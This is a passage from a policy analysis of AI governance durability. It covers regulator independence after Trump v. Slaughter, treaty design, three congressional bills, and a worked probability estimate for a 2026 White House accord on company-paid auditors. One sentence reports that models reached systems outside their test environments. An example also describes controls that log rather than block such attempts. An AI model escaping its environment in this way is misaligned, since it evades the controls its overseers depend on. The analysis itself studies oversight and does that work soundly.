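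Private regulators would also have few customers. One with two of the five frontier developers as clients could lose half its income by being strict with one of them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. It also sees liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the way to attach consequences to a developer's other duties. Ball's proposed protection from lawsuits would remove part of that liability and could make a lenient certificate more valuable.

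Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every case. For frontier AI, one compromise would be for the government to assign each developer a private evaluator and give more work to evaluators whose findings held up. Evaluators would then compete on accuracy instead of for customers. Developers could no longer leave a slow or incompetent evaluator, so they would need a way to appeal.

### Giving a policy defenders

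A statute is the simplest protection against a change of government, because a president can cancel a decree without Congress. Congress can put basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, in the statute and leave technical thresholds to an agency that can update them. This keeps the law useful for longer, although a hostile agency could set the thresholds so high that the law covered nobody.

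In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened to major US reforms after Congress passed them. Those that lasted had usually changed the interests of the people affected. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it abolished the agency that had set fares, and airlines bought aircraft and built hubs to suit the new market, so few of them wanted to return to regulation. The 1986 tax reform, by contrast, removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates. It spread its benefits thinly across taxpayers, while each industry that had lost a tax break had a strong reason to ask for it back. Congress restored many of these tax breaks over the following years.

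An AI testing law could create its own defenders. Independent laboratories would earn money from the tests, and insurers might use the results to set premiums. Developers that had already paid for compliance might object to a repeal that let new competitors avoid the expense. But these defenders can also make a rule worse. A laboratory that sells a required test has a financial reason to oppose replacing it with a rival's better one. If it succeeded, the testing industry would have captured the rule.

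Having defenders does not guarantee that a reform will last either. Patashnik classed the US market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, as a durable reform, partly because power companies held valuable permits. Within a few years, court rulings and new regulations had made those permits almost worthless.

Overlapping rules in different jurisdictions can also help commitments last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring frontier developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A company that has to prepare such a framework for California, New York and the EU would save little if one of them repealed its rule. The overlap duplicates paperwork, though, which burdens smaller companies most. Regulators can reduce this burden by accepting the same document, as long as each keeps its own power to enforce its rule.

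Federal pre-emption would remove much of this protection in a single vote. The Great American AI Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, proposed such pre-emption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would have overridden so many state laws.

### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves of agency independence

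For most of the past century, Congress could insulate an American agency by putting several members with fixed terms in charge and letting the president dismiss them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit on dismissal was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. Rebecca Slaughter was one of the two commissioners Trump had dismissed in March 2025.

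According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed for-cause removal protection. An agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them on behalf of the United States. An AI regulator with real powers would do at least one of these.

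The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it sided with the Fed by five votes to four, finding that the government was unlikely to win its case (DLA Piper, 2026). A new AI commission would have no such history. The Court did not settle the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or directly address officials below the head of an agency. The dissenting justices warned that the president could now dismiss the leaders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission without cause. Lewis's finding that agencies with fixed terms lasted longer comes from years when courts still upheld protections against dismissal, so it is a weaker guide to the future.

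According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still require a minimum number of members before an agency acts, demand more than a simple majority for decisions, or require the Senate's consent for more appointments. It can also set procedures that every agency must follow. These measures slow an agency down, which protects existing rules much better than it protects enforcement.

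A voting rule meant to protect an AI regulator can help a president who wants no enforcement. A five-member commission might allow no more than three members from one party and require four votes for any decision. If a president dismisses the two opposition members, the remaining three cannot repeal a testing rule, but they also cannot penalise a developer for breaking it.

American commitments that need enforcement therefore need an enforcer outside the president's control. Congress could let state attorneys general sue under the federal law, or let people harmed by a violation sue for damages. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal that public-interest groups be allowed to sue has become more relevant for the same reason. The drawbacks of private lawsuits include weak cases that companies settle to avoid legal expenses, and a court may hold that a public-interest group cannot sue because it has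 suffered no injury of its own.

### Insulation, industry and later voters

An agency insulated from politicians can drift closer to the industry it oversees, so countries that can still insulate their agencies should also require them to publish records of their meetings, and should give outside groups a role.

In the United States, a company no longer needs to win over a commission's members one by one if it can persuade the president to dismiss those who disagree. Close control by elected politicians makes capture easier to correct after an election, but it also lets a well-connected company influence several agencies through one office.

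Entrenchment, or making a policy deliberately hard to change, also raises a question of fairness. A legislature that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal its AI law gives its own voters more power than later voters. In the United States and Britain, an ordinary statute cannot reliably impose such a requirement, because a later majority can repeal the requirement itself. A required delay is easier to justify. A law could require a government to publish its reasons and wait six months before weakening a safety rule, with an exception for emergencies. Later voters could still have the rule weakened, but companies and outside experts would have time to object.

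A compulsory review every three years, with the law staying in force unless legislators change it, is a better way to correct mistakes than automatic expiry. If a law expires automatically, opponents can end it just by blocking the renewal vote.

### Clauses that help a treaty last

If a treaty required four years' notice, no US president could start and complete a withdrawal in a single term. But few governments would accept that much notice for a technology that changes every few months. One or two years is more realistic, perhaps with a ban on giving notice in the first few years, like the one in the Paris Agreement.

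Drafters also have to decide who must join before a treaty takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it is still not in force because several have refused. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries that produced 55% of developed nations' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to join, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a lot of bargaining power.

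An AI treaty could take effect once countries with a set share of the world's AI computing power have joined. Suppose one country has 60%, another has 25% and the rest have 15%. A threshold of 50% would let the largest country block the treaty. With a threshold of 35%, the others could start without it, but the treaty would then cover only 40% of the world's computing power. The lower threshold suits duties that are useful even if some countries stay out, such as reporting accidents. A limit on dangerous training would need the higher threshold, since otherwise members could be holding back while their main competitor carried on.

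Escape clauses let a country suspend a duty temporarily without leaving. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that these clauses help agreements last, provided that using them costs something. Suppose future cooperation is worth 8 to a government and suspending its duties costs 3, for example in compensation to other members:

- In a normal year, complying costs 2. The government gains 6 by complying (8 − 2) and 5 by suspending (8 − 3), so it complies.
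- In a political crisis, complying costs 10. It would lose 2 by complying (8 − 10), gain nothing by leaving and gain 5 by suspending, so it suspends its duties and stays in the treaty.

Any price between 2 and 8 would work. Below 2, the government would suspend its duties every year, and above 8, it would leave in a crisis rather than pay. Drafters should be careful about which AI duties they allow a government to suspend. A late report does little lasting damage, but suspending a limit on training for a year could result in a model that nobody can take back.

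Verification reassures members that others are complying, but it also exposes secrets. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) suggests that AI chips could occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would check a sample of chips against the developer's records, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a sample of readings. The method is designed to limit how much inspectors learn about the model, but it would require changes to chips and agreement on who inspects them.

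Inspections also have to last as long as the commitment they check. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections only until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from 2008, and left the treaty in 2019.

Scheduled reviews help a treaty keep up with technology. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the new limits bind all members without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could update its list of dangerous abilities this way. Some governments would stay out rather than risk losing such a vote, and a majority could also use the procedure to weaken the limits.

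### Three proposals before Congress

Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan later revised it. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who published an outline in November. Maloy was its only Republican sponsor.

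Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three bills would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Because they all put the regulator in the same department, the bills differ little on appointment. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* a separate commission would not be much safer. Commerce Department bodies also depend on Congress's yearly budget unless a statute funds them another way, so a levy in the final text would protect the regulator more than any promise of independence.

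| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check on developers | Independent audits and incident reports, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Government evaluators inside companies, with civil penalties |
| How a hostile administration could weaken it without repeal | Accept poor audits and ignore the reports | Approve everything | Withdraw the evaluators and stop seeking penalties |
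| What might still work | Published information that states and courts can use | Little, if approval becomes automatic | Developers' liability for harm their models do to third parties |

The entries in the last two rows are inferences from how each proposal would work.

The FRONTIER Act has the lightest duties, which may help it last because companies would gain less from repeal. As introduced, it scaled those duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Gujarat experiment applies most directly to the Act's audits. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the audits could become a formality while the law remained in force.

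The MONITOR Act would create the strongest barrier to dangerous models, but it would also give officials the most valuable decision to sell. A week's delay could cost a developer a great deal, so a corrupt official could demand money or favours for a prompt approval. A government could also delay approval for a company that had displeased it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this risk more than theoretical. Deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce both risks.

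The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government, which avoids the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. Schiff has also supported placing monitors inside companies, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called "truly independent monitors" one of the most promising suggestions. Evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may come to share its outlook, so the agency should move them regularly between developers.

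Liability is probably the most durable part of the SAFE AI Act. If injured people can bring claims themselves, no administration can end enforcement by doing nothing. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, so states could keep enforcing stronger rules.

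If enacted, any of the three would be a federal statute and, on paper, equally hard to repeal. None has been enacted yet. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The SAFE AI Act could be especially vulnerable to a change of government because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, those measures would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. The new administration would inherit a regulator with few results and hardly anyone who depended on it. If incident reporting and the hiring of evaluators started immediately, the law would have more than a year to gain supporters before the new president took office.

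## A worked assessment of the September 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises about the most capable AI models. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. An executive order introduced the term the same day but left existing legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name*.

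The text fills a single page. The longest published extracts are in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
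- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after meeting the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting by the end of January, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

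The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Trump called it "morally binding", but Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

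The question is whether the companies will still be carrying out the accord on 30 June 2029. The answer counts as yes if, in the previous twelve months, an outside auditor has seriously tested the controls at four or more of the six companies and reported to an independent board committee. This test leaves out the internal teams because outsiders can rarely see what they do.

### Step one: legal form

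Any of the six companies can leave the accord by saying so or by letting its auditor's contract run out. The president can drop it too, but that would not stop a company from paying an auditor. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

A company that breaks its commitments might still face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue firms that deceive the public. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) made this argument about the pledges that companies gave the Biden White House. The argument is sound for a clear falsehood, such as claiming to have an auditor that does not exist, but much weaker for a promise of "robust" controls, because a court would have to decide what "robust" means. A first offence also usually leads to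 an order to stop rather than a fine.

The present FTC seems unlikely to sue companies over the accord. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the commission to review its own investigations, with the aim of removing burdens on AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that oversees the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

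The 2023 pledges are the nearest precedent. Five of the six companies made them, all except SpaceX's xAI, and 16 companies scored an average of 53% for keeping them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the pledges were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such regulation, so by their own terms they should still apply, though hardly anyone now mentions them.

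Hiring an auditor is easier than most of what the companies promised in 2023, and Rugaber and colleagues note that some already take similar steps. If each company independently had a 75% chance of completing a first audit by mid-2028, the chance that at least four would do so would be 83%. But the companies watch one another, and one prominent departure could lead to others, so this assessment uses 70%. If at least four do complete one, it uses 85% for the chance that they continue until January 2029.

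### Step two: corruption

The accord gives officials little to sell, since no company needs a licence or a passing grade from the government. Reports on its origins describe persuasion by an executive but mention no payments. Officials do control other things the companies want, such as chip export licences and federal contracts, so someone could trade leniency on the accord for a favour elsewhere.

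Secrecy would make such a trade harder to notice. The administration has kept confidential its separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, under an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. If officials also ran the accord confidentially, outsiders could not tell whether they treated one company more gently than another.

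The assumed chance that no corrupt deal weakens the audits is 98%. It is this high because the accord leaves officials little to decide, and it is not a judgement of their honesty.

### Step three: capture

The industry's influence on the text is unusually well documented. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he then drafted the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both had made the 2023 pledges.

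This largely meets the last part of Carpenter's test for capture, on the industry's intent and its effect on policy. The test also requires showing that policy moved away from the public interest, which is harder. The accord replaced no federal rule, so it adds something compared with existing law. It would look more like capture if Congress treated it as a reason not to pass a stronger law. The purpose of the task force is also disputed. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the task force will prevent overregulation, but by mid-October the task force was telling companies to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

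The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the January deadline applies to each company's own internal minimum. Each company finds its own auditor and presumably pays it, since the accord names no one else to do so.

The wording limits even an honest auditor, who must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its software to record but not block a model's attempts to enter outside systems. If the software records every attempt, the auditor can report that the control works, even though the model can keep trying.

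For these reasons, the assumed chance that the audits are a serious test is only 45%. It is no lower because the companies have reputations to protect, and an auditor protecting its own may insist on a wider scope.

### Step four: changes of power

The Democratic Congress that takes office in January 2027 cannot cancel the accord, because Congress never approved it. Its committees can demand the audit reports, which would embarrass a company that had none. But the prospect of such demands might also make the reports less candid, since a company that expects a subpoena may prefer its auditor to put little in writing. The 70% and 85% assumptions already allow for these opposing effects.

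A new president takes office on 20 January 2029. A Democratic successor might drop the accord as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's AI policies, but would more likely want stricter rules than no rules. Companies that expect stricter rules have a reason to keep their auditors. A Republican successor might keep the accord but lose interest in it. Either president would also have little time to make a difference, because an audit finished in autumn 2028 still counts on 30 June 2029.

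The assumptions are a 60% chance that the White House changes party, a 15% chance that the practice then stops by the end of June, and a 10% chance that it stops if the same party stays. The reversal formula gives:

R = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13

The practice therefore has an 87% chance of surviving the first months of the new presidency.

### The estimate, and the same duties in a statute

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the estimate is their product:

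0.70 × 0.98 × 0.45 × 0.85 × 0.87 = 0.23

The accord has about a 23% chance of meeting the test, or 51% if the audits don't have to be serious. People may disagree about whether the accord will last largely because some of them count an audit that tests very little and others don't.

For comparison, suppose Congress wrote the same four duties into a statute, the president signed it by mid-2027, and it took effect immediately. A regulator could fine companies that had no audit, but the companies would still choose and pay their auditors. All the figures in the table are assumptions, with a plausible range in brackets.

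| Assumption | Accord | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| At least four companies complete a first audit by mid-2028 | 70% (50–85%) | 85% (70–95%) |
| No corrupt deal weakens the audits | 98% (90–100%) | 96% (85–100%) |
| The audits are a serious test | 45% (20–75%) | 55% (30–80%) |
| The practice lasts until 20 January 2029 | 85% (70–95%) | 95% (85–99%) |
| The White House changes party | 60% (40–80%) | 60% (40–80%) |
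| The practice stops by 30 June 2029 if it does | 15% (5–40%) | 8% (3–25%) |
| The practice stops by then if it does not | 10% (5–20%) | 5% (2–10%) |

The statute does slightly worse on corruption because officials would decide whom to fine, which gives them something to sell. It does only a little better on the quality of the audits. A regulator could reject a worthless report, but the auditors would still depend on the companies for work. For the statute, R is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.068, which leaves a 93.2% chance of surviving the new president's first months:

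0.85 × 0.96 × 0.55 × 0.95 × 0.932 = 0.40

If the errors in the seven assumptions are independent, combining their ranges on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 9% to 40% for the accord and 20% to 59% for the statute. The ranges overlap considerably, although errors about auditors would probably shift both estimates in the same direction.

The gap between the two central estimates is 16.9 percentage points. Because the inputs multiply, the share each one receives depends on which the assessor changes first. Dividing the gap in proportion to the logarithm of each change avoids this:

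- more serious audits: 6.1 points
- more companies starting: 5.9 points
- the practice lasting until January 2029: 3.4 points
- surviving the new president's first months: 2.1 points
- greater exposure to corruption: −0.6 points

### Which assumption changes the verdict

Someone deciding whether to rely on these audits mainly needs to know if they are more likely than not to exist in mid-2029. The next table shows the effect of varying one assumption at a time across its range.

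| Assumption changed | Accord | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Companies starting | 16–28% | 33–44% |
| Corruption | 21–23% | 35–41% |
| Seriousness of the audits | 10–38% | 22–58% |
| Lasting until January 2029 | 19–26% | 36–41% |
| Party change | about 23% | 39–40% |
| Stopping after a party change | 19–24% | 35–41% |
| Stopping without one | 22–23% | 39–40% |

No single change within these ranges brings the accord to 50%. Even if the audits were certain to be serious, it would reach only 51%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that anyone who needs outside audits in 2029 can't count on this promise to provide them.

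The statute's estimate passes 50% once the chance of serious audits exceeds 69%. No other assumption could do this alone, even at its most favourable possible value. Suppose a public body assigned and paid the auditors and rechecked some of their work, as in the Gujarat experiment on factory pollution, and this raised the chance of serious audits to 80%. The statute would then reach 58%, and the accord would reach 41%, about as high as the statute without the change. Who picks the auditors may matter as much as whether Congress passes a law, although the 80% is a guess that the Gujarat experiment supports only loosely.

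The election forecast hardly affects the accord's estimate. Raising the chance of a party change from 40% to 80% lowers the estimate by about half a point. The forecast would matter more for a later date, since a hostile president would then have years to discourage the audits.

### What to watch in 2027

Meeting the first deadline will be weak evidence that audits will be serious. A company that wants a serious audit will almost certainly hire an auditor by 31 December, but so will most companies that want a formality. If the first kind of company has a 95% chance of hiring on time and the second kind 90%, an on-time hire raises the probability of serious audits only from 45% to 46%, while a missed deadline lowers it to 29%.

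A published audit that criticised a signatory's controls would be better evidence. Assume a 40% chance of seeing one by the end of 2027 if the audits are serious, and a 10% chance if they are not. If one appears, the probability of serious audits becomes:

(0.45 × 0.4) / (0.45 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 0.77

The accord's estimate then rises from 23% to 39%. If none appears by the end of the year, the estimate falls to about 18%.

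| When | What to look for | How it should move the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The auditors' names, who pays them and what they may test | Up if an auditor can choose its own tests |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards that outsiders can read and check | Down if companies keep them private |
| About February 2027 | The task force's report, due after 120 days | Up if it proposes common standards or assigned auditors |
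| During 2027 | A release that a company delays because of an audit | Up sharply |
| During 2027 | A company that replaces an auditor after criticism | Down sharply |
| During 2027 | A bill with these duties that Trump is willing to sign | Towards the statute's figure |
| At any time | A signatory leaves, or Microsoft or Amazon joins | Down or up, mainly through the number of companies taking part |

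A serious incident at one of the six companies would also be informative, but on its own it would be weak evidence about the audits. The assessor should find out whether the auditor had already warned the board about the weakness, and what the board did.

### Mistakes an assessor could make here

A signed document does not guarantee a change in practice, and assuming that it does is the easiest mistake to make here. The executive order renaming AI is an example. It asked federal agencies, which answer to the president who signed it, only to change a term. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some of them still wrote "AI" more than two months later. The accord asks much more than that of private companies.

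The 2023 pledges are a closer match for the accord than executive orders are, even though they are a single case. Trump revoked 64% of Biden's executive orders within a year, but an assessor who applied that figure to the accord would be using the wrong base rate. Revoking an order ends the duties that depend on it, whereas the accord's audits depend on the companies.

Comparing the accord with a statute is misleading if the assessor forgets that the statute doesn't exist. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, although the accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps". If the chance of such a law by mid-2027 is 20%, again an assumption, the estimate for the duties in either form is:

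0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.26

The prospect of a law therefore adds only about three points to what someone should expect today.
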